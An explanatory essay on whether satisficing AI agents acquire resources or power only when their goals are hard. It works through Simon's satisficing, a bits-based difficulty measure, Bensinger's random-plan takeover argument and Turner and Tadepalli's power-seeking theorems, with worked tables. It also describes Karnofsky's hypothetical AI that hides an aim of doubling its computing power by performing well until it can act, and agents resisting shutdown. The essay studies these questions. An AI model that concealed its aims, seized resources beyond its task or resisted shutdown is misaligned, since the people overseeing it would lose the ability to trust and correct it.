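# Do satisficing agents seek power only when their goals are hard? Goal difficulty, agent capability and resource acquisition

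## What a satisficer is and what makes a goal hard for it

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan it judges good enough, while a maximizer looks for the best plan. AI safety researchers are interested in satisficers because of an old worry about maximizers. An agent can achieve almost any goal a little better with more money, more computers and fewer people able to interfere, so a maximizer has a reason to seek all three. A satisficer might not seek them, because it can settle for a plan that is good enough.

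Whether an AI agent seeks power may depend on what people ask it to do. Suppose an office gives an agent a small budget and a web browser and asks it for ten paperclips. It could get them in many ways, most of which involve taking them from a drawer or buying them from a shop. Then the office asks the same agent for ten billion. The budget is too small to buy that many, so nearly every plan that works probably begins with the agent acquiring more resources, such as capital, factories or suppliers, even though it is no greedier than before. Does a satisficer leave extra resources alone when its goal is easy, and go after them only when its goal is hard?

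The word "satisficing" comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Economists at the time assumed a decision maker who knows every option, works out the consequences of each and takes the best. Simon thought that real people could not do this. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described someone who forms an aspiration about how good an option to hold out for, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. He was concerned with the effort of thinking, not with restraint. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, and that a player looking for a clearly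 winning line might need to examine fewer than 100.

### Three meanings of satisficing

Writers now use the word for at least three different things, and telling them apart takes one piece of decision theory. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's standards. To find the expected utility of a plan, list the outcomes it might have, multiply the utility of each by its probability under that plan, and add up the results:

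EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a plan's expected utility is its chance of success. In *Mild optimization*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, an AI has the job of painting one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It might have two plans, one with a 0.999 chance of success and the other with a 0.9999 chance.

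To satisfice can mean to stop searching at the first acceptable option. In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) gives the example of a diner who walks down a cafeteria line and takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. Such an agent's choice depends on the order in which it finds the options. Simon admitted that he could not predict which of several winning moves a chess player would choose, because no theory gave the order of search. On this reading, the car-painting AI takes whichever of its two plans it finds first.

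People also call an agent a satisficer when it maximizes a utility function that has a cap. Simon's example was a house seller who treats every price above $15,000 as equally satisfactory. The pink-car function is capped too, because a second pink car adds nothing. But the cap applies only to outcomes, and the agent still maximizes expected utility when it chooses a plan. It will prefer a plan with an expected utility of 0.9999 to one with 0.999, and a plan with 0.99999 to both.

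The threshold can also apply to expected utility itself. In Arbital's version, the AI may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95, and both of its plans qualify. Simon drew a similar example from linear programming, where a planner can check whether a programme's pay-off exceeds a fixed amount instead of looking for the highest one. From here on, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility is at least a threshold t, and the good-enough plans are those that reach t.

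That definition doesn't specify which good-enough plan the agent will choose. The agent would be satisficing whether it painted the car with a plan that only just clears 0.95 or with one that succeeds with probability 0.99999999. The definition doesn't require the agent to do no more than it has to, although the word "satisficer" suggests this.

Satisficing also does not imply modest wants. Schmidtz points out that a person can settle for "enough" while having a very immoderate idea of enough, such as being a millionaire by thirty, and that an optimizer may want very little. A threshold can be ten billion paperclips as well as ten. The threshold definition also takes no account of why an agent settles. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, reserves the word for someone who aims at the good enough purely for its own sake, as opposed to someone who wants as much as possible but has a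 competing reason to take less, for instance because the better option would violate somebody's rights. Motive could matter in practice, because an agent that settles only because further search takes too much effort will presumably stop settling once search becomes easy.

### Resources, power and mild optimization

Resource acquisition means gaining money, computing power, access, influence or protection from interference beyond what the agent received for the task. For example, an agent with a budget for making paperclips acquires resources if it persuades the finance department to give it a second budget, but not if it only spends the first one on paperclips.

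Power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes. Acquiring resources is the usual way to increase it, but an agent can also keep its power without gaining anything visible. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) describe power-seeking as keeping options open and staying alive, so an agent that only prevents its own shutdown would count as seeking power.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as resources and survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* credits the idea to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, and gives a rough statement of it: a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals and will hence pursue it. The inference from usefulness to pursuit is easy to grant for a maximizer, which will take any action that raises its expected utility, however slightly. It is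 much less obvious for a satisficer, because usefulness alone gives it no reason to act. More money might well improve its odds of getting ten paperclips, but it might not need the money if a trip to the drawer already reaches its threshold.

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal adequately without pressing for ever better or more certain results. Arbital's example is an AI that paints one car pink and then stops, without trying to raise its score by tiny amounts. Mild optimization differs from having a low impact on the world, because an AI that tries as hard as it can to eliminate its side effects is still optimizing intensely. Designers want mild optimization, and satisficing is one proposal for producing it. According to Arbital, a satisficer's threshold permits mild optimization but does not guarantee it.

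### Measuring how hard a goal is

How hard it is to get ten paperclips depends on who is trying to get them and from where. A commenter on the essay *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, though it is equally desirable in both places. A useful measure of difficulty therefore has to refer to the agent and the means it already has.

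One way to do this starts from the agent's ordinary conduct. Take the plans that the agent would normally come up with and carry out, starting from its present means, and give each plan the probability with which it would normally occur. The result is the base distribution. Where nobody knows the agent's habits well enough, those of a trusted model can stand in, such as a competent person doing the same job. Now draw a plan at random from this distribution, and let q be the chance that it is good enough. The difficulty of the goal is

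difficulty = log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits

Suppose the office wants a thousand paperclips by tomorrow morning, and one in eight of the agent's ordinary plans would reach the threshold. Then q = 1/8, and since 1/q = 8 = 2<sup>3</sup>, the difficulty is 3 bits. Every halving of q adds one bit, so a goal that one ordinary plan in 1,024 achieves has a difficulty of 10 bits, and a goal that every ordinary plan achieves has a difficulty of zero. If the office opens an account with a wholesaler and q rises to 1/2, the difficulty of the same order drops to 1 bit.

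Raising t can only shrink the set of good-enough plans or leave it unchanged, so a stricter threshold is never easier for a given agent. The office can make the threshold stricter by asking for more paperclips or by asking for the same ten with greater certainty. A 0.95 chance of ten paperclips may be easy for the agent to achieve, while almost nothing it ordinarily does may achieve a chance of 0.999999.

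This is a working measure for this question, not an established quantity. Its form comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which proposed counting the outcomes at least as good as the one an agent achieved, dividing by the number of all possible outcomes, and taking the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal. The smaller the fraction, the more bits of "optimization power" the agent has. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default probability, so that 2 bits means a default chance of 1/4 of doing as well. Optimization power describes a result after the fact, whereas difficulty uses the threshold in place of the achieved result and so describes a task before anyone attempts it.

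Difficulty applies to plans, whereas Yudkowsky's main definition applies to outcomes. He also speaks, however, of plans with "improbably" high expected utility relative to a measure over all possible plans. He observes that people judge a problem from a base level of intelligence. They hardly count it as an achievement to find a solution that is obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. Measuring difficulty relative to ordinary conduct builds in such a base level.

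A goal's measured difficulty can depend heavily on the baseline, as an exchange in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* shows. A reader set two tasks. The first is to output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, so the task takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The second is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Vastly more strings qualify, so this task takes fewer bits of optimization, yet it is plainly harder. Yudkowsky replied that the string of identical bits really would be harder to find for someone guessing at random, with no insight into how the checker works. It looks trivial because we immediately think of a short program that produces it. Measured against what a programmer would ordinarily do, the identical bits have a difficulty close to zero and the song has a considerable difficulty, which agrees with common sense.

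This approach requires somebody to specify the base distribution. The commenter who gave the taco example thinks that finding the right default is the entire problem, which seems fair for absolute values of q. Two observers with different models of an agent's habits will get different values, and nobody can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion plan by watching an agent work. Comparisons are more reliable, because it is often clear which of two goals is harder for an agent with a given set of habits, even when both estimates of q are poor.

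Bits of difficulty also don't measure how drastic a successful plan is, so an agent may pursue an easy goal by drastic means. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next toss. By Yudkowsky's measure, this goal takes less than one bit. The AI might still vaporize the coin, then build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, to power an endless check that the coin is gone.

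### The share of good-enough plans that acquire resources

In Simon's model of 1955, someone who finds no satisfactory option can lower the aspiration or start to consider options that had not come up before. The more persistent the searcher, the more it relies on new options. A satisficer with a fixed threshold cannot lower it, so when its ordinary plans mostly fail it has to turn to rarer ones. Some of those will acquire resources. Others will merely be cleverer or slower, or make better use of what the agent has. What matters is the proportion, and it may change with the threshold:

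s(t) = P(the plan acquires resources | EU(plan) ≥ t)

Here s(t) is the share of good-enough plans that acquire resources, with each plan weighted by its probability under the base distribution. Suppose a plan drawn from that distribution has a 1/8 chance of being good enough and a 1/16 chance of both being good enough and acquiring resources. Then s(t) = (1/16)/(1/8) = 1/2. When the threshold is so low that every plan passes, s(t) is the probability that a plan drawn from the base distribution acquires resources. The intuition about the paperclip agent is that s(t) is near 0 for ten paperclips and rises towards 1 as the target approaches ten billion.

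The share equals the chance that a satisficer acquires resources only if the satisficer picks among its good-enough plans in proportion to the base distribution. Under a different rule, an agent with a share of 1/2 could always acquire resources or never do so. When the share is 1, the rule makes no difference because every good-enough plan involves acquiring resources.

There are five main views about this quantity and its importance. The first is the intuitive one: modest goals leave plenty of plans that need nothing extra, while a plan picked at random from those that achieve something very ambitious will almost certainly gather resources along the way. The second, supported mainly by Turner and Tadepalli's theorems, is that satisficers tend towards power at every threshold, because a powerful position keeps more outcomes within reach and so serves most goals an agent might have. The third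 is that a modest goal gives no protection, since even an agent that wants ten paperclips can always make a little more sure of getting them, and a threshold doesn't rule this out. The fourth, close to Thorstad's position, is that even a hard goal does not make power-seeking the default, because the arguments for instrumental convergence establish less than they need to. The fifth is that the rule for choosing among good-enough plans matters most. Its proponents look to designs such as the quantilizer, which draws at random from the best fraction of the base distribution.

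## The view that hard goals require acquiring resources and modest goals do not

In MIRI's April 2023 essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger argued in detail that hard goals require acquiring resources. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

### Bensinger's random plan

Bensinger uses "plan" to mean a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards some state that is hard enough to reach. Thoughts and written output count as actions, so a plan can consist largely of research. He imagines giving every plan that could be written in an existing formal language a probability that depends on its length. He doesn't give a formula, but his readers took him to mean that shorter plans are more probable. He then imagines drawing plans at random until he finds one that would achieve a technological goal far beyond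 present human abilities, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a human brain at high speed). Nothing else is known about the plan. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would, with very high probability, kill everyone.

He gives three reasons. First, emulating a brain is so hard that a successful plan usually has to involve gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering and controlling as many resources as possible and removing potential threats. Third, humans are both resources and threats. A plan could put our bodies to other uses, along with the food, water, air and sunlight we need, and we might interfere with it by building a rival AI that carries out a different plan.

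Bensinger concludes that the danger is "in the task itself" and not in self-awareness or some other feature of the agent, so it doesn't require anyone to hate people or want power. He claims only that the vast majority of successful plans are deadly.

Bensinger's argument, like s(t), concerns the share of plans that have some property. But he draws from all plans that could be written down instead of the agent's ordinary ones, and killing everyone is a far stronger property than acquiring resources, which even a plan that starts with a bank loan has. To answer the question about satisficers, we need only his claim that gathering resources makes a hard plan more likely to succeed.

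His argument depends heavily on the condition that the state be sufficiently hard to reach, because his reasons get weaker as the goal gets easier. Taking ten paperclips from a drawer requires no new technology. A plan that began by taking control of the office's supplies might be slightly more reliable, but nearly all the plans without that step work too. Knowing that a plan works is therefore almost no evidence of whether it includes that step. For brain emulation, knowing that a plan works rules out nearly everything a person would think of first, and the remaining plans may have a lot in common.

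One objection is that people pursue ambitious goals all the time without killing anybody. Bensinger answers that the impressive plans we know of came from humans, who share most of their values, ways of thinking and abilities, while an AI's plans could come from a very different distribution.

### Ambitious aims and modest ones

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applies a similar condition to the AI's aims in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that a powerful AI is dangerous if its aims are both ambitious and different from the ones people intended. By an aim he means a state of the world that the system makes calculations and plans to reach, as a chess program does with checkmate. Controlling the whole world would help with almost any aim, including making a lot of money. Karnofsky knows many people who want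 to make a lot of money, but none of them is trying to control the world. One human in a world of humans can't do it, and some people would think it wrong even if they could. He suspects that future AI systems will be able to do it and that it will be hard to reliably train them to have such scruples.

He allows two exceptions. The first is an aim so easily satisfied that controlling the world wouldn't help, such as sitting in a chair for five minutes. The second is an aim that rules out using such control, such as winning the world chess championship "fair and square". Winning that way may be extremely hard, but most ways of gaining an advantage through money or force would not count. So a goal can be hard without requiring more resources if the person who sets it restricts how the agent may reach it.

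Karnofsky doubts that AI systems will end up with aims as easy as sitting in a chair if developers keep pushing them to do more ambitious things. He imagines a system whose hidden aim is to double its computing power. It performs well for its users because it has to stay in use until it gets the chance. Once it succeeds, it stops performing well, so people modify or replace it. After many rounds of this, the remaining systems have aims that are harder to satisfy, and at some point an aim is hard enough that controlling the world would help. He calls this a stylized story and finds this part of his case less convincing than the rest. If he is right, a system that seems to have a modest goal may not really have one. Even the modest aim in his story involves acquiring resources, though far fewer than taking over the world would.

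The claim about modest goals requires some idea of a goal that an agent can finish. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a Task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a Task, because it covers paperclips anywhere in space and at any future time, and more effort always gives a better result. Putting ten paperclips on a certain desk by five o'clock seems to be a Task for a satisficer. Once it has a plan with a 0.95 chance of success, a more laborious plan would not satisfy its criterion any better. A maximizer with the same goal might never run out of ways to make success a little more certain. Arbital illustrates this with an enchanted broomstick that fills a cauldron and floods the workshop.

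Arbital cautions that limiting the goal may not be enough. The AI's parts need limits too, since a system with a bounded goal might contain a process that tries to improve its use of memory as far as possible. A Task, like a threshold, also leaves the agent free to use more effort than necessary and to do damage elsewhere.

A Task can also be very hard. Karnofsky mentions the goal of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells. The job is confined to one plate and could have a deadline, but nobody knows how to do it, and most successful plans would presumably involve developing a lot of new biotechnology. For this view to hold, a goal can count as modest only if the agent can finish it with what it already has.

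### A set of plans with numbers

Suppose an agent makes boxes of paperclips. Its base distribution has 95% of the weight on plans that use only the agent's own means and 5% on plans that first acquire resources. Plans of the first kind produce from 0 to 10 boxes and plans of the second kind from 0 to 100, with every amount in each range equally likely. The output of each plan is certain and the agent's utility is the number of boxes, so a plan is good enough if it produces at least t boxes.

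Take a threshold of 9. Only a tenth of the own-means plans produce between 9 and 10 boxes, so the good-enough ones have a weight of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Of the acquiring plans, 91% produce at least 9 boxes, which gives a weight of 0.05 × 0.91 = 0.0455. The chance q that a random plan is good enough is the sum of the two, 0.1405. The share of good-enough plans that acquire resources is then 0.0455/0.1405, or about 32%. For any threshold up to 10,

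s(t) = A / (A + B), where A = 0.05 × (100 − t)/100 and B = 0.95 × (10 − t)/10

Here A is the weight of the good-enough plans that acquire resources, and B is the weight of those that don't. B is zero above 10.

| Threshold t | Good enough with own means (B) | Good enough and acquiring (A) | Chance q | Difficulty in bits | Acquiring share s(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.0495 | 0.9045 | 0.1 | 5% |
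| 5 | 0.475 | 0.0475 | 0.5225 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 9 | 0.095 | 0.0455 | 0.1405 | 2.8 | 32% |
| 9.9 | 0.0095 | 0.04505 | 0.05455 | 4.2 | 83% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 5.3 | 100% |

The share hardly moves for the first half of the agent's range and then shoots up just below 10. To see why, compare the odds that a good-enough plan acquires resources with the odds for any plan, which are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19:

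A/B = (1/19) × [(100 − t)/100] / [(10 − t)/10]

The last factor is how many times more likely an acquiring plan is to be good enough than an own-means plan. At a threshold of 5 it is only 1.9, because 95% of acquiring plans and 50% of own-means plans pass. As the threshold rises from 0 to 10, the share of acquiring plans that pass falls only from 100% to 90%, while the share of own-means plans that pass falls from 100% to zero. The factor is 9.1 at a threshold of 9 and about 90 at 9.9. It reaches 19 at a threshold of about 9.52, and above that threshold most good-enough plans acquire resources.

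The share depends on how close the goal is to the limit of the agent's own means, and difficulty in bits is only a rough guide to that. When the threshold rises from 9 to 10, the difficulty increases by less than 2 bits, but the share rises from 32% to 100%. In this example, Bensinger's phrase "sufficiently hard to reach" means 10 boxes or more. A more capable agent would have a higher limit, so the steep rise in the share would occur at a higher threshold.

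For modest goals, the share of plans that acquire resources never falls below 5%, the rate among the agent's ordinary plans. An easy goal lets the agent act as it usually does, so it makes the agent no safer than usual.

### What the example assumes

Most of this result comes from two assumptions we built into the example. One is that acquiring plans can produce up to ten times as many boxes as the others, which is a strong form of the claim that resources are useful. The other is a hard limit on what the agent can do with its own means. Suppose instead that one plan in a hundred, taken from the 95% that use the agent's own means, is ingenious enough to produce anything from 0 to 100 boxes without acquiring anything. The acquiring share then levels off at 5/6, or 83%, for every threshold from 10 up to 100. If five plans in a hundred were like that, it would level off at one half. Acquiring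 plans would still make up a larger share for hard goals than for modest ones, but the agent would often have an alternative.

The example treats all acquisition alike, so borrowing a colleague's printer counts as much as seizing a factory. Because every plan's output is certain, the agent can't improve its odds by spending more. Real agents are never certain of success, and critics of modest goals rely heavily on that fact. The share also covers only plans for a single goal, and counting the outcomes that different goals might favour can give a different answer.

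### Whether a random plan is like an AI's plan

Readers who commented on Bensinger's essay argued mostly about the random draw. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, asked why choosing plans by their length in a formal language should describe stochastic gradient descent well, or any better than it describes human learning. Stochastic gradient descent is the usual way of training a neural network, by adjusting it in many small steps that reduce its errors. Pope pointed out that any process that generates plans counts as random sampling under some weighting, so the conclusion depends on which weighting is right.

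Several readers replied that training does favour simple solutions. One said that ordinary training produces networks with much the same tendencies as those found by trying random settings until some work well. Another objected that a preference for short plans differs from a preference for simple internal models, which then generate plans. An AI could favour simple models without favouring short plans.

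One reader suggested it might be enough that an AI's plans come from a different distribution from ours, and asked why an arbitrary distribution would contain the same kinds of plans. Pope disagreed. He said that people also learn in different ways and that doesn't make them complete enemies, and that networks that learn from human data pick up at least some human tendencies. Another commenter went further and called language models distillations of human thought, but added that this didn't make them safe.

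Bensinger had already conceded part of this in a footnote, where he wrote that neither random plans nor the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans are a particularly good approximation for machine-learning systems. He argued that we feel comfortable about plans because the ones we know are weak or come from human brains, whereas AI systems lack a human makeup and won't stay weak forever. He also doesn't think that learning to imitate people would make a very capable system human, because a system can model people, as it can model clouds, without being what it models.

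This dispute matters more for whether a plan would be deadly than for whether it would acquire resources. If Pope is right and an AI's plans are much like ours, an AI with an order for ten billion paperclips would still need more capital. But its humanlike habits would lead it to raise that capital in a more acceptable way, such as by asking investors for money instead of stealing it.

Another commenter accepted the weighting by length but doubted that deadly plans would dominate, because a plan that first takes over the world may be much longer than one that simply does the job. Under a common convention, each extra bit of length halves a plan's probability. Suppose a harmless plan works half the time, and a version that begins with a takeover always works but is ten bits longer. Learning that the plan worked doubles the odds of the takeover version, but its extra length divides them by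 1,024, so the harmless plan is still 512 times as probable. The takeover version is more probable only if the harmless plan works less than once in 1,024 attempts. The objection is therefore strong for goals of moderate difficulty and much weaker for the superhuman goals that Bensinger had in mind.

The same commenter suspected Bensinger of assuming an AI that tries to maximize its chance of success. If the AI instead searched through plans and took the first that seemed good enough, whether it chose a dangerous one would be an empirical question about its tendencies. Such an AI is Simon's satisficer, and the base distribution is meant to represent those tendencies.

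Another commenter agreed that a random successful plan would be a disaster, but thought the argument was mostly circular. The commenter expected such plans to consist of instructions like "run this strange program on your computers and then do what it says", where the program turns out to be an extremely powerful AI. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan causes harm. He preferred to talk about action sequences rather than programs, because people tend to think of a dangerous program as a lion they can keep in a cage. A dangerous sequence of actions is still dangerous if the AI only recommends it and people carry it out.

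That seems a good answer to the charge of circularity. But the claim that the danger lies in the task rather than the agent looks weaker if the damage comes from a powerful AI that the plan creates, because an agent is then responsible for the damage.

Alex Turner, who proved the theorems on power-seeking with Tadepalli, disputes that claim in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). He distinguishes two meanings of the claim that "most" roads lead to power. In instrumental convergence, "most" refers to goals, whereas in what he calls success-conditioned convergence, it means that most of the plans that achieve one hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Bensinger's argument is about the latter, and s(t) is one way of measuring it. Turner objects that "most plans" means nothing until somebody says how probable each plan is. An AI that hates lying will settle on a different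 plan from one that hates people, so weighting plans by length assumes something about how AI systems come up with them.

On Turner's account, the world does determine what he calls the alignment tax, which is the difference in the chance of success between an AI that picks the plan most likely to succeed and one that picks the safe plan most likely to succeed. If no safe plan works, the task itself is dangerous, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever. If safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from how the AI chooses. In between, both matter. He leaves open the weaker claim that training an AI hard for success will tend to produce one that selects dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

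A commenter on Turner's post thought that Bensinger's claim might still be a good first explanation, and compared it to an explanation about gas in two equal containers with an open door between them. Closing the door will almost certainly not trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door fast enough could do it, but the explanation is fine for ordinary purposes. The commenter argued only that Turner hadn't shown that AI plans are unlike gas particles, and didn't claim to know that they are alike.

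In the invented plan set, which of them is right depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 5, a satisficer that draws plans at random until it finds one that is good enough needs 1.9 draws on average, or about 2.1 if it rejects any plan that acquires resources, so rejecting those plans barely lengthens its search. At 9.9, rejecting them raises the average from 18 draws to about 105, and an agent with no particular reason to reject them will probably acquire resources. Above 10, a satisficer that rejects them can go on drawing forever without finding a plan that is good enough.

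## The view that satisficers tend towards power at every threshold

Turner's theorems cover many goals at once, and they suggest that a satisficer tends to choose outcomes that require power whether its threshold is low or high. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), by Turner, Tadepalli and three other colleagues, proved this kind of result for agents that always act optimally. Turner extended it to satisficers later that year, and in 2022 he and Tadepalli published a general version, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

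### From optimal agents to satisficers

The 2021 paper models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states and actions that move an agent between them with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number. The paper proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries, roughly because a surviving agent has many possible futures and a destroyed one has only one.

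Turner then noticed that the proof hardly depended on optimality. It required only that a powerful agent can bring about more outcomes, and that there are more ways to choose from a large set than from a small one. Both are also true for a satisficing agent.

His satisficer chooses among outcome lotteries. An outcome lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50% chance of a banana and a 50% chance of an apple, and every plan produces one. The agent finds all the available lotteries whose expected utility is at least t and picks one of them uniformly at random. For any set X of lotteries,

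P(choice from X) = (number of lotteries in X that reach t) / (number of available lotteries that reach t)

If nothing reaches t, the formula gives zero. The agent counts lotteries, so the number of plans that produce each one doesn't matter. If fifty plans lead to the same ten paperclips on the same desk and one plan leads to a warehouse full of them, Turner's satisficer has two options and takes the warehouse half the time.

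### Orbits, copies and retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate their argument with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in only three ways. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Going right counts as seeking power because he stays alive and can still choose between the two fruits.

The orbit of a utility function is the set of functions we get by rearranging its numbers among the outcomes in every possible way. If death, the cherry and the apple are worth 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four.

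Let A be the set of lotteries the agent can bring about without gaining power, and B the set it can bring about with power. B contains a copy of A if swapping the labels of some outcomes turns A into a subset of B. It contains n copies if there are n such swaps and each leaves the other copies unchanged. The swaps must also leave the whole set of available lotteries unchanged. In Pac-Man, swapping death with the cherry turns {death} into {cherry}, and swapping death with the apple turns it into {apple}, so B contains two copies of A.

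The probabilities have to match too. Suppose going right gave Pac-Man only a 90% chance of getting the fruit he aimed for, while going left still meant certain death. Relabelling can't turn a certain outcome into a 90% chance of something, so there would be no copies and the theorem would not apply. This is a serious restriction, because attempts to acquire resources often fail. Turner accepts that the symmetries often won't hold exactly, but he doesn't think the tendency depends on exact symmetry. A little irregular randomness would hardly stop agents from trying to stay alive.

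A decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if changing its utility function can move its choice from A to B. Two conditions guarantee this when B contains copies of A. First, the procedure ignores labels, so if we swap two outcomes and also swap their utilities, the agent is as likely to choose the relabelled option as it was to choose the original. Second, adding options to a set never makes it less likely to contain the agent's choice. Turner's satisficer meets both conditions because it considers only whether a lottery reaches t, and adding lotteries to a set never removes any that do.

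Suppose that under some utility function the agent is more likely to choose death than a fruit. If we swap the utilities of death and the cherry, the agent becomes as likely to choose the cherry as it was to choose death, because the procedure ignores labels. Its chance of choosing death falls to its earlier chance of choosing the cherry, so the new function favours survival. Swapping death with the apple gives another function that favours survival. Turner and Tadepalli show that no two of these swaps produce the same function, so at least twice as many functions in the orbit favour survival as favour death.

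### The theorem and the procedures it covers

In general, if B contains n copies of A, then in the orbit of every utility function

(number of functions that favour B) ≥ n × (number of functions that favour A)

A function favours B if it makes the agent more likely to choose from B than from A. A function that makes the two equally likely is a tie and counts for neither. So at least n/(n + 1) of the functions in the orbit either favour B or are ties.

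Turner and Tadepalli prove this for a variety of procedures:

- maximizers, including those that pick at random among equally good best options;
- minimizers, which choose the lottery with the lowest expected utility;
- Boltzmann-rational agents, whose chance of choosing a lottery grows exponentially with its expected utility;
- agents that draw a fixed number of lotteries at random and take the best of them;
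- satisficers with any threshold;
- quantilizers whose base distribution gives every lottery the same probability.

They also prove it for every procedure, sensible or not, whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. An agent that aims for the worst outcome it can find will also tend to keep Pac-Man alive, because for most utility functions the worst outcome is one of the fruits. Mixing procedures doesn't remove the tendency, so an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximize or satisfice has it too.

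The theorem does not cover decision procedures that cannot be redirected by changing the utility function. Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example is an agent that always picks death.

### One example at three thresholds

In Turner's example for satisficers, a robot chooses between a cherry on one side and a banana and an apple on the other. The side with two fruits represents what the robot can get with more power. The fruits have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, assigned in every possible order, and the robot picks uniformly at random among the fruits whose utility reaches the threshold. The last three columns of the table give its chance of picking the banana or the apple.

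| Cherry | Banana | Apple | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

All three fruits pass at a threshold of 1, two pass at 2, and only one passes at 3. If the robot's ordinary plans are equally likely to lead to each fruit, the goal's difficulty rises from 0 bits to about 0.6 and then 1.6. The average chance of choosing from the larger set is 2/3 at all three thresholds.

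The average chance of choosing from the larger set stays at two-thirds because each fruit has each utility equally often across the six rows. A procedure that ignores labels therefore chooses each fruit equally often on average, and two of the three fruits are in the larger set. The threshold affects how the chance varies from row to row but not the average.

The theorem is about how many rows favour the larger set, not about the average, and that number varies with the threshold. Six rows strictly favour the larger set at a threshold of 1, two at 2 and four at 3. The number is low at 2 because of ties. Turner and Tadepalli's own satisficing table, which uses utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, shows the same pattern. Two of its six columns strictly favour the larger set and four are ties, although the caption claims a strict preference in two thirds of the columns. The theorem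 still holds, because no column favours the smaller set.

Averages also avoid an odd feature of the theorem's notion of "most". As a reader of the paper pointed out, one option can beat a second for most utility functions in an orbit, the second can beat a third for most of them, and the third can beat the first for most of them.

### Counting outcomes instead of plans

So on Turner's account, easy goals give no protection against power-seeking. We can see why this disagrees so sharply with the intuitive view by returning to the agent that makes boxes of paperclips. Its plans produce up to 10 boxes with its own means and up to 100 if it acquires resources first. If we treat each whole number of boxes from 1 upwards as an outcome, and count "seven boxes with nothing acquired" and "seven boxes after acquiring resources" as different outcomes, there are 10 outcomes without acquisition and 100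 with it. A satisficer that picks uniformly among the outcomes that meet its threshold behaves quite differently from one that picks among its ordinary plans.

| Threshold | Passing outcomes without acquiring | Passing outcomes with acquiring | Acquiring share, counting outcomes | Acquiring share, counting plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 91% | 5% |
| 5 | 6 | 96 | 94% | 9% |
| 9 | 2 | 92 | 98% | 32% |
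| 50 | 0 | 51 | 100% | 100% |

The share counted by outcomes still rises a little, from 91% to 98%, because the goal is fixed and the highest outputs all require resources. If we also average this share over every possible rearrangement of the utilities among the 110 outcomes, it is 100/110, or 91%, at every threshold that at least one outcome reaches.

Both columns describe the same agent with the same means. Under its ordinary conduct, 95% of the weight falls on the 10 outcomes it can reach with its own means, and the other 5% is spread over the 100 that involve acquiring resources. Each outcome in the first group is therefore 190 times as likely as each in the second. Turner's satisficer instead gives every reachable outcome the same weight. The result comes from this equal weighting and depends very little on the threshold. For hard goals, counting outcomes and counting plans give the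 same answer, because every outcome or plan that meets the threshold involves acquiring resources.

Random behaviour plainly isn't dangerous, which seems to count against the claim that choosing at random leads to power. Turner replies that the claim is about choosing outcomes at random, not actions. A Pac-Man who moves at random soon dies, so the game nearly always ends early. If he instead picks one of the game's possible endings at random and steers towards it, he will probably have to survive the first level, because most endings lie beyond it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

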